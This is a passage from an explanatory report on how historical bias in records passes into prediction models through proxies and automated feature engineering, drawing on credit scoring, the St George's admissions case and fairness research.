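# Historical bias in training data and how automated feature engineering can amplify it

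## How past records become a prediction model

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use prediction models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a fraud inspection. A prediction model is a formula that estimates an outcome for a new person from patterns in earlier people's records. Historical bias is past or present injustice reflected in those records, even when they are complete and accurate. Feature engineering turns raw records into the inputs, or features, that the formula uses. Software that automates this work may try hundreds or thousands of candidate features, and the people responsible for the model may not notice which ones reveal a person's race, sex or origin.

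### From credit records to a yes or no

Credit scoring is a convenient example because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, once built a credit score and publicly documented it. Congress had asked how scoring affected groups legally protected from discrimination, and the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the model the Fed's staff built to find out. TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, supplied anonymous records for the same 301,536 people at two dates, June 2003 and December 2004. The staff could therefore compare what a lender could have known in June 2003 with what happened over the next 18 months.

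The staff then had to choose the target, the outcome the model predicts. They called a person "bad" if any account fell 90 or more days behind during those 18 months, or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off (the lender writing the debt off as a loss). A person whose accounts all stayed clean was "good", with an allowance for one payment up to 30 days late. The staff left out everyone in between, and everyone whose file held too little recent information to score. That left 200,437 people, 28 percent of them labeled "bad". Another team could reasonably have drawn the line at 60 days, or counted dollars lost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that creditworthiness is a construct that came out of the problem of extending credit, not a trait people simply have or lack.

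The inputs were 312 ready-made summaries of each credit file, such as the age of the person's oldest account. None recorded race or sex, which the law bars from scoring models. The staff divided each input into ranges (for example, an oldest account of one or two years, or of eight years and more) so that each range could have its own weight.

Training searches for the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The Federal Reserve staff coded good outcomes as 1,000 and bad ones as 0, then chose the weights that minimized the sum of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. Suppose the only input is whether a borrower's oldest account is less than four years old, and 600 of 1,000 borrowers with newer accounts paid, compared with 850 of 1,000 with older accounts. The squared error is smallest when everyone in the newer group gets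 600 and everyone in the older group gets 850, which are the recorded repayment rates on a scale of 1,000. These predictions would be the same whether the 400 borrowers in the newer group who fell behind were careless or had only ever had access to expensive loans.

With more inputs, the weights become points that add up to a score. The Federal Reserve model has a separate part for people with two or fewer accounts. In that part, a person loses 425 points for having five or more public records and seriously delinquent accounts with over $100 owed. The total score is 1,000 times the predicted chance that the person will pay, so a score of 500 means even odds.

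Builders normally keep some records out of training so they can test the model on cases that played no part in shaping it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows an imaginary loan model through these steps, splitting 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for choosing among versions and 300 for the final test. The test records come from the same past as the training records, so a model can score well on the test and still carry whatever injustice the two sets share.

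The last step is the cutoff, which turns the score into a yes or no. A lender who sets it at 800 accepts anyone with at least an 80 percent predicted chance of paying. Raising it to 900 avoids some defaults but also rejects everyone who scores between 800 and 900. If the predictions are right, 80 to 90 percent of those people would have paid. Applicants worry about being wrongly rejected, as Suresh and Guttag note, while lenders may worry more about approving people who do not pay.

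The same cutoff can also accept very different shares of different groups. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, a 2025 conference paper, reports median scores, on the scale that commercial lenders use, of 743 for White people, 604 for Black people, 671 for Hispanic people and 768 for Asian people. A cutoff of 700 would accept more than half of the White and Asian groups and fewer than half of the Black and Hispanic groups, even with no information about race in the formula.

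### Making and choosing the inputs

Raw records rarely contain the most useful input ready-made. A loan file may list monthly payments of $1,500 on a mortgage, $100 on a car and $400 on other debts, along with a monthly income of $6,000 before tax. *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending, combines these figures by dividing the $2,000 in total payments by the $6,000 in income, which gives 33 percent. Someone with the same payments and twice the income would be at 17 percent. A formula that adds points for payments to points for income can only approximate that difference in burden. If the ratio is an input, the formula needs only a single set of weights. An analyst who thinks of the ratio, computes it and adds it to the table has done feature engineering by hand.

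Feature selection is the choice of which candidates to keep. The usual check is to fit the model with and without an input, and to drop the input if the predictions are about as good either way. The Federal Reserve staff started with the best single predictor among the 312, then repeatedly added whichever remaining candidate helped most, until no addition raised a measure of the distance between good and bad borrowers by more than 0.75 percent. They then retested each input already in the model against the same threshold, which they described as somewhat arbitrary. Nineteen inputs remained. An informative input can fail this test if another input in the model already supplies the same information. An input can also pass for reasons nobody has examined, because the test measures only how much it adds to prediction.

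For transparency, the staff ran the whole procedure by fixed rules, whereas commercial builders often add their own judgement. Automated machine learning (AutoML) goes further by having software do the work. The software combines and transforms the raw columns into many candidate inputs, keeps the ones that improve prediction, and chooses and tunes the model. A recent variant, described in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026), uses a language model to estimate which of two candidate inputs is more likely to improve the result.

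### Historical bias and other faults in data

Suresh and Guttag argue that "the data is biased", a common explanation for unfair models, covers problems that have different causes and need different fixes. Their framework separates seven sources of harm, three of which concern the records.

Historical bias, in their account, arises when the world as it is or was leads to a model that does harm, even if the builders measure and sample that world perfectly. Suppose that lenders in a city refused mortgages to Black families for two generations. The grandchildren inherit less and have thinner savings, so they miss more payments when a job ends. Even if the training data records every missed payment accurately and covers everyone in the city, the model will still rate the grandchildren as riskier borrowers because of what the lenders did. An early version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding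 Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, makes the same point about crime, noting that even a perfect measure of it might reflect the historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

Representation bias occurs when a sample has too few people of some kind, and the model then works badly for them. About 20 percent of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had no commercial credit score, and the staff left them out when fitting the model. Black people, younger people and residents of lower-income areas were more likely to lack a score. A lender's own records have a similar gap because they show repayment only for applicants whom the lender approved and who took the loan. In 2025, the online lender Upstart tried to fill this gap by adding past applicants who had borrowed elsewhere. Upstart reports in its *Letter to Shareholders* that the gain in accuracy was more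 than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won.

Measurement bias is a fault in what the records capture about the people in them. It can come from watching one group more closely than another. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that monitors one site more strictly and so records more errors there. It can also come from a measure that is less reliable for some people. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used credit scores are noisier signals of default for groups that US lenders have historically under-served. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that the scores are about 5 percent less accurate for minority borrowers.

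Keeping the three apart is useful in practice because they respond to different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She gathers more records of women who had them, and the model improves. A colleague who is hiring lab technicians has a model that rates women as less suitable. He also gathers more records of women, but nothing changes. His problem is measurement, because the model learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates and the new records contain the same kind of ratings. More data from the same source will not fix historical bias either, though Suresh and Guttag think that deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling parts of the population may reduce it.

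The remaining four sources of bias arise after data collection. Aggregation bias occurs when one model is used for groups for whom the same input means different things. Learning bias occurs when the choice of what to optimise widens differences in performance. Evaluation bias occurs when builders test the model on unrepresentative data, and deployment bias occurs when people use it for a purpose it was not made for.

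*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that the gap in average credit scores between White and Black Americans is 97 points at age 30 and still 92 points at age 60. Unequal family wealth and missing or noisy records could both contribute to this gap, but its size alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids or limits as a basis for unequal treatment. For US lenders, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

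A model built without these traits may still use them indirectly, because other inputs may reveal them. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys the many definitions of a proxy and finds that their central element is the capacity of an input, or a combination of inputs, to recreate the omitted trait. His standard example is zip code as a proxy for race in lending. He treats being a proxy as a matter of degree, and an input can be both a proxy and a legitimate predictor. The Federal Reserve found that length of credit history served partly as a proxy for age but still strongly predicted repayment after its staff removed age from the comparison.

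The literature also uses "proxy" in a second way, which causes much confusion. Suresh and Guttag use it for any concrete measurement of something that nobody can observe directly, such as arrests as a measure of crime. Tschantz sets that use aside, and so does the rest of this report, where a proxy is always an input, or a set of inputs, that reveals a protected characteristic. When the outcome that matters is unobserved and a recorded outcome serves as the target instead, the recorded one is called a stand-in outcome. A systematic difference between the two is called label bias.

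In law, disparate treatment means deciding by a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means using a neutral rule that falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is now in dispute in US lending. The law firm note *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) describes a federal rule, in effect since July 2026, under which the main credit discrimination statute does not recognise disparate impact.

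### Four views of where the fault lies

Many researchers think the bias starts in the records, and that a model trained on an unjust past will mostly repeat it. Others put more weight on automated feature search, which can combine inputs that each look harmless into a proxy for a protected trait, among so many other features that reviewers miss it. A third group disagrees with both, arguing that richer inputs make decisions fairer because they let a lender recognise reliable borrowers whom a cruder rule would have refused. Still others think the choice of inputs matters less than the error of training a model on a stand-in outcome that understates or overstates the real one for some groups.

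Much of the disagreement is about whether learning amplifies the gap between groups or only copies it. Amplification means the gap is larger in a model's outputs than in the records or the method used for comparison. People who blame the inputs also have to show that reviewers can find proxies among hundreds of candidate inputs, and that removing or altering those proxies helps the people it is meant to help. Lawmakers and courts also have to choose between testing what goes into a model and testing how its decisions affect different groups.

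## The view that models repeat the injustice in their records

Some models are trained to predict past decisions, such as whether an admissions panel invited an applicant to interview. Their predictions are most accurate when they follow the panel's habits, including its prejudices. Suppose the panel invited women less often than men with the same grades. A model that scores men and women alike will make more errors on the panel's records than one that gives women lower scores, so training pushes the weights towards lowering women's scores.

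### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first round of admissions. He and the other assessors had previously read the written applications and chosen whom to interview. They rejected about three-quarters of applicants in this round, and about 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer, so the first round decided the outcome for most applicants. The school had 2,500 applicants a year according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, or 2,000 according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988).

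Franglen studied how the assessors made their choices, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the program's gradings showed a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the assessors' in 1979, when the school ran the program alongside them. Administrators took the match as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. Franglen had also hoped that the program would be fairer, since it would apply the same rules to every applicant.

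The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it, using each applicant's surname and place of birth as proxies to create a new input, "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman lowered it by three on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a single applicant. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls finding an administrator, William Evans, processing applications in November 1986. He asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. He then asked him to enter the same applicant as a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would have been rejected. The 18-point difference is exactly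 the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson report that the school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, instead gives the figure as up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in one year. The commission chose not to serve the school with a formal notice, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

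The inquiry had unusually good evidence because anyone with access to the program could read its weights, including the 15-point penalty, whereas nobody could have inspected the assessors' judgment so directly. But the school had used the program for years while its weights were readable. Staff who reviewed the program noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. In 1984 Evans raised concerns, and according to Collier his manager told him to keep them confidential. The school later said that it had not known about the racial element.

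The school's overall numbers also looked reassuring. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge found that this was partly due to clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. At St George's, 37 percent of the non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, many of them with the grades they needed, compared with 11 percent of the Caucasian students.

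Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. Its match with the panel makes this plausible but doesn't quite prove it. If the program and the panel agreed on 90 to 95 percent of 2,000 applications, they disagreed on 100 to 200, which is more than the 60 applicants in question. The program could have treated minority applicants somewhat better or worse than the panel did and still matched it that closely. There is separate evidence that human selectors reacted to names. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (1995), McManus, Richards and colleagues followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990 and found that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did.

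### How a postcode carries the gap

The obvious remedy at St George's would have been to delete race and sex from the program. How much that helps depends on what remains in the data, as a small example shows.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 500 applicants, 200 of them qualified. Past selectors accepted 90 percent of the qualified people in group A and 60 percent of those in group B, ignoring where applicants lived. Ninety percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in postcode 1, and everyone else lives in postcode 2. Someone then trains a model on these decisions, deleting the group column but keeping postcode.

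| Qualified applicants | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180, of whom 162 got in | 20, of whom 18 got in |
| Group B | 20, of whom 12 got in | 180, of whom 108 got in |
| Both groups | 200, of whom 174 got in | 200, of whom 126 got in |
| Score the model learns | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Within a postcode, the model cannot tell the groups apart, so it gives every qualified person there the same score, the postcode's past acceptance rate. Group A's average score is then 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.846, and group B's is 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.654. The gap in the selectors' decisions was 30 points, and about 19 of those remain in the model's scores even though it never had the group column. A cutoff between the two postcodes' scores would widen the gap again.

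In this example, postcode is unrelated to qualification, but training uses it because it helps predict the prejudice. If the model predicted the overall acceptance rate of 0.75 for every qualified person, its average squared error would be 0.1875. Using postcode lowers the error to 0.1731, and using the group column itself would lower it to 0.165. Postcode therefore gives 64 percent of the improvement that group membership would, and a feature-selection test based only on accuracy would tend to keep it.

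The same 64 percent of the gap survives. If a share *p* of group A lives in postcode 1 and the same share of group B lives in postcode 2, the surviving fraction is (2*p* − 1)². The term is squared because residential separation affects the result twice, first when training turns the old decisions into postcode scores and again when the model assigns those scores to people. At *p* = 0.7, only 16 percent of the gap survives, about 5 points. If the groups live entirely apart, the whole gap survives.

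Deleting the group column also changes who is disadvantaged. The 20 qualified people from group A who live in postcode 2 had a 0.90 chance with the old selectors and now score 0.63. The 20 from group B who live in postcode 1 rise from 0.60 to 0.87, but most of group B rises only from 0.60 to 0.63.

### Accurate records of unequal lives

The St George's panel and the selectors in the postcode example misjudged people. Replacing their decisions with a sound measure of who was qualified would have left the model no prejudice to copy. But past injustice can also change people's lives in ways that the records capture correctly.

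Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes inaccurate records from accurate records of the effects of injustice. When prejudiced managers write unfair performance reviews, women look like worse employees than they are, and better data would correct the mistake. When discrimination keeps Black workers in low-wage jobs, their low recorded earnings are accurate. Hellman expects the errors to shrink as data collection improves, and thinks researchers have given too little attention to the accurate records.

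Her argument begins with a life insurer and Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. The abuse makes Amy more likely to die in the coming year, even if she leaves her abuser, so an insurer that prices its policies accurately will charge her more. Although the insurer did not abuse Amy, it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price, and the abuse now costs her money as well. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A person or institution compounds a past injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse.

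Her next case has a looser link between the injustice and the decision. Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills for the job. The employer may know nothing about her school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because it chose which criteria to use and how much weight to give them. She accepts that the state bears more of the blame.

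Darnell's case comes closest to a model with many inputs. Employers have discriminated against him because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender realises that relying on income disadvantages Black applicants more, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment. The search finds credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all three, since predatory loans can damage credit, stress can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The lender has changed its inputs but may still be penalising Darnell for the same discrimination. Hellman thinks a search could find predictors less affected by discrimination, but only if the builder explicitly designs it to do so.

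For Hellman, compounding an injustice counts against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it, such as an employer's need for skilled workers or a lender's need to be repaid. She allows that the principle may change the result only for people who fall just short of the usual standard, such as some loan applicants. She also recognizes that an insurer acting alone would lose customers to competitors if it spread the cost of Amy's risk across everyone's premiums, so a law may have to bind all insurers. A 2015 count that she cites found that 42 US states had laws against at least some insurance discrimination toward victims of domestic violence.

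A lender will rarely know that injustice explains why an input predicts repayment. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that their reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the evidence of it is weaker. More accurate predictions would not solve the problem either, since the insurer's estimate of Amy's risk was already correct.

Several philosophers share her unease but explain it differently. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off would better explain the intuitions. The two duties differ if a lender rejects Darnell for a reason unrelated to discrimination, because he ends up just as badly off but the lender has not used the injustice against him. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic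 Prediction*, puts more weight on the effects on society. If a past injustice has left merit unevenly distributed between groups, accurate sorting reproduces that pattern where a more random procedure would not, and the pattern can undermine people's equal status.

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) object that Hellman's principle fails to separate cases that seem morally different. They compare two ways of sending out police patrols. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to respond to crimes under way. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have raised crime rates, and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches. Both therefore compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

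Loi and colleagues' own test is whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime. Past crime locations would mostly stop predicting future ones, since crime would be spread more evenly, though a busy station would still attract pickpockets. They want more caution about using evidence that fails this test to punish or restrict people.

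Applied to lending, the test would probably allow some inputs that trouble Hellman. A low income would make a loan harder to repay even in a just society, whereas a postcode that predicts default only because of past segregation would no longer predict it. Under the test, there would be little objection to using Darnell's income, but Hellman would still see a reason to hesitate.

All of these arguments assume something about whether the records are accurate, which often can't be checked from the records alone. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two common assumptions. They distinguish the traits a decision-maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's ability to succeed at college, from what can be measured, such as test scores and school grades. The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements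 closely reflect the traits. Under the second, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying traits, so any gap between their measurements comes from how the traits were measured. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend at the same rate, although the police arrest one far more often for the same crime. A model trained on the arrests would probably learn to discriminate, and nobody could show this from the arrest records.

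Each assumption supports a different rule. If the measurements are sound, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly. If the groups are equal in underlying ability, the decision-maker can avoid discrimination by making sure the groups receive similar results overall. The first rule passes on any distortion in the records. The second, when the groups really do differ, gives members of the better-performing group worse decisions than their abilities justify. The postcode example avoided the choice between these assumptions only because it stated that the groups were equally qualified. A real builder would have to decide whether the 30-point gap reflected a difference in ability or a distortion in the records.

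Friedler and colleagues also give "we're all equal" a second reading. Someone may accept that groups differ today and still hold that a decision should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. A college that wants to admit the highest achievers at the moment of application will look for accurate measurements, while one that sees admissions as a way to equalise opportunity may set aside real differences. A person who holds this second view can agree that Darnell's income is low and predicts repayment but still oppose using it against him, and more repayment data would not change their mind.

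### When prejudice decides whose outcomes anyone sees

The main objection to this view is that a model need not copy the prejudice of past decision-makers. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2019) studied records in which prejudice affected whose outcomes were recorded. An employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring them, and police learn whether someone was carrying contraband only after a search. If a model is trained on such records to predict the outcome, greater past prejudice against a group can make the model more favourable to that group.

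A hiring example shows how this can happen. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all with identical CVs. A manager interviews them but doesn't record her impressions in the data. In each group, 50 applicants interview well, and 80 percent of them would succeed in the job. The other 50 interview badly, and 40 percent of them would succeed. Overall, 60 percent of each group would succeed. The manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 40 percent chance of success, but requires at least a 60 percent chance for group B. She therefore hires everyone from group A and only the 50 strong interviewees from group B.

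If a builder trains a model on the CVs and the group column, the model's scores depend on what it predicts and whose records it uses.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the manager hired | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The manager's decision | All applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Success, counting rejected applicants as failures | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 |

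In the top row, the model favors group B, reversing the manager's prejudice. She demanded more of applicants from group B, so those she hired were stronger than their CVs suggested, and the model predicts that extra strength for every applicant from the group. In the other two rows, the model repeats her prejudice. Predicting her decisions copies her double standard directly. Counting rejected applicants as failures also copies it, though indirectly, because she rejected more people from group B and some of them would have succeeded.

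Rambachan and Roth prove this for a general model of police searches. Officers search a pedestrian when the chance of finding contraband reaches a threshold *c*, but they lower the threshold to *c* − *τ* for Black pedestrians, where *τ* measures their prejudice. They act partly on behaviour that the data don't record. The people they search therefore tend to be more likely to carry contraband than others with the same recorded traits, and a model trained on searches overestimates everyone's risk. As *τ* grows, officers search more Black pedestrians who gave them little cause for suspicion, so the overestimate for that group shrinks, and it disappears if they search every Black pedestrian. The overestimate for white pedestrians stays the same, so the model recommends fewer searches of Black pedestrians than it would if the officers had been less prejudiced.

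The proof depends on three assumptions. The outcome is visible only for people the decision-maker selected. The decision-maker holds one group to a different threshold. She also acts on useful information missing from the data, because otherwise the people she selects would be no different from others with the same records. In the hiring example, if the manager had learned nothing from the interviews, her hires from group B would have been no better than other applicants with the same CVs, and the score of 0.80 could not have arisen.

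The outcome itself must also be free of prejudice, which is a hard condition to meet. It fails if an officer plants evidence on Black pedestrians or a manager marks down good work. If the manager in the example failed to credit three in ten of the successful people from group B, their recorded success rate would fall from 80 to 56 percent, below group A's 60, and the reversal would disappear. Rambachan and Roth also leave open what happens under other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, or when a decision-maker's judgements are less reliable for one group.

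Deleting the group column does not change the model's predictions if the remaining inputs reveal group membership perfectly, so the disfavoured group keeps its advantage through a proxy. If the inputs reveal membership only partly, the group may gain or lose, depending on whether the additional people whom prejudiced officers search have recorded traits more like those of the average Black pedestrian or the average white one.

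Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, covering more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as the information missing from the data. They then simulated different levels of prejudice by discarding the results of half the searches, choosing which half so that Black people made up between 80 and 95 percent of the searches that remained. As the prejudice increased, a model predicting contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search decision, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. The pattern holds in real data with a realistic mix of traits, but Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice themselves, in the form their theory assumes, so the simulation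 does not show how often real decision-makers discriminate in this way.

St George's trained its program to predict the panel's decisions, so the inquiry's findings fit the theory. If Franglen had instead fitted it to the exam results of students already at the school, the panel's prejudice might have worked in favour of applicants with non-European names, because the panel had held them to a higher standard. The same could happen at a lender that predicts repayment from its own past loans, if its loan officers used to demand more of Black applicants. This doesn't help Darnell, though, because his income is low as a result of what employers did to him, and a model that predicts repayment correctly will still give him a lower score because of it.

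## The view that automated search through many inputs hides discrimination

In the postcode example, a reviewer had one column to check, and most people know that an address can reveal someone's race. Many models have hundreds of inputs, and it may be that none of them looks suspicious. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that deleting race or sex from such a model may achieve little. If the records hold enough details about each person, they write, training will determine how much membership of a protected group matters to the outcome "whether or not that information is an input". The deleted information is still spread across the remaining details, which computer scientists call redundant encoding.

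This argument does not require the software to be prejudiced, because training uses any input that lowers the error, as it did with postcode. When a builder notices an input that reveals the trait and deletes it, training shifts weight to others that reveal it less obviously.

A builder who reviews a model's inputs by hand can sometimes catch one that could discriminate. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law about Evolv, a company whose software predicted which workers would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. Evolv left it out because it knew that distance could also reveal race, since American cities are segregated. Other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst describe models like this as "too good". Distance really did predict who would quit,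 so cleaner records would not have helped Evolv.

### When a neutral input works because of the group it reveals

An input can be correlated with race without being useful for that reason. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) therefore defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so.

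Firms that practised redlining met both conditions deliberately. After US laws barred banks and insurers from using race, many refused to serve mostly Black areas, and the refusal was useful to them because it kept out Black customers. But a firm can also meet both conditions without knowing it, when a protected trait predicts something the firm may legitimately care about and the available neutral data cannot predict it more directly.

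Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, inherited gene changes that greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Suppose half the members carry such a variant, compared with 1 percent of other applicants, and expected claims are $1,000 a year for a carrier and $200 for anyone else. Members then cost an average of $600 a year and non-members $208, so the model charges members almost three times as much.

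If the insurer also had everyone's genetic results, group membership would not improve its cost predictions, because a carrier costs $1,000 whether or not she belongs to the group. Membership was useful only because it revealed genes, so the insurer was proxy discriminating for genetic information. If the insurer knew everyone's race instead, membership would still help predict costs, since among Black applicants alone, members would cost $600 on average and non-members $208. The higher price falls mainly on Black people, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination for race. They assume in this example that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any difference in life expectancy between Black applicants and others.

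The same test separates Evolv's case from redlining. A long commute gives workers of any race a reason to quit, so distance would probably still predict quitting among workers of the same race. Using distance could have a disparate impact without being proxy discrimination. Many cases are mixed, like the Federal Reserve's finding about length of credit history and age.

Prince and Schwarcz think proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law bans the use of a trait that helps predict the outcome and no available neutral data can supply the same information more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest case, since nearly everyone with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence develops the disease. An insurer's model without the test result could use family history or visits to the website of a Huntington's support group. If a regulator banned those too, the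 model could use television viewing, spending or location data. People rarely discriminate this way by accident, because they usually start with an idea of why an input should predict the outcome, while software starts from correlations. When people choose the inputs, a regulator can also check a short list of familiar proxies, such as zip codes.

Car insurance is less clear-cut. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have found carefulness hard to measure. Inputs that reveal sex can therefore improve the predictions of a model that isn't allowed to use sex directly. As more cars carry devices that record sudden stops, insurers can measure careful driving directly, and inputs that reveal sex become less useful.

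More data can therefore supply the fact for which sex was only a rough guide, such as driving style, but it can also supply better proxies for a trait that is predictive in itself, such as a gene. Prince and Schwarcz expect both to happen within a single model. Sex predicts how long people live partly because men and women differ in smoking and dangerous work, which an insurer could measure, partly because of hormones, and perhaps partly because of social roles that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that it is extremely hard to know in advance how much a particular model will rely on proxies.

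### Inputs that no person proposed

An analyst who computes a debt-to-income ratio by hand first needs a reason to consider it, which gives her or a colleague a chance to ask why the input belongs in a lending model. Automated methods remove that chance at different points.

Deep Feature Synthesis, which James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni published in 2015, builds inputs from linked tables. A bank might have one table of customers, one of their accounts and one of card purchases. The software applies standard operations, such as sums, averages and counts, to the purchases on each account. It then applies them again to the results for each customer's accounts, to produce inputs such as the customer's highest average purchase on any account or total number of Saturday purchases. A person chooses the tables, the operations and how many times to stack them, but nobody proposes the individual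 inputs. Customers who keep the Jewish Sabbath would have few Saturday purchases. An analyst who wrote that calculation herself would probably have questioned whether Saturday purchases were relevant to repaying a loan.

The number of candidate inputs grows quickly even within a single table. Fifty columns form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the columns in each pair, taken in one order, gives 4,900 new inputs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 82 hours, or two working weeks. A second round using both the original and new columns would give about 49 million.

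Software therefore has to filter the candidates. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 15 methods that use language models to make inputs, describes how some of these methods have inherited an older strategy of creating a large pool of candidates and then selecting a subset. Guaranteeing the best subset would mean training a model on every possible one, which is more than a million models for only 20 candidates, so the software usually takes shortcuts. Eight of the 15 methods instead add inputs one at a time and keep each one only if it lowers the error on records set aside for checking.

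An analyst reviewing candidate inputs could ask whether each one predicts the outcome and why, but the filter checks only whether it does. Postcode would easily have passed that check in the admissions example. Some researchers have built searches that also penalise unfairness, but searches usually test only for accuracy.

A neural network goes further, because it creates its own inputs during training without producing a list of them. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the original columns by weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Later layers combine those signals in the same way. One unit might combine shopping, working hours and neighbourhood in a way that roughly sorts applicants by national origin, and the network's builder would see only a row of weights. A person can still ask why each original column was included, but can't ask the same about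 the combination by name because it doesn't have one.

Language models seem to bring some of the reasoning back. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, 2023) presents CAAFE, a method that gives a language model a description of the dataset, repeatedly has it propose new inputs with written explanations, and then tests the proposals. CAAFE improved predictions on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not. This gain was about as large as that from replacing logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

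The explanations give a reviewer something to read, which a sum of two unlabelled columns does not. But an explanation of why Saturday purchases might predict repayment need not mention religion, and it can also be wrong. In *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, Lim and Yoon (2025) tested whether six language models could identify the most important columns in eight datasets, tell whether each column raised or lowered the chance of the outcome, and choose sensible dividing values. Reliability varied widely across datasets. One poor rule treated low glucose with low insulin as a sign of diabetes, although high glucose is the usual sign. A filter would probably discard a rule that predicts badly, but it would keep an input that predicts well for a reason the explanation gets wrong. Such an input could predict well because it reveals which group a person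 belongs to.

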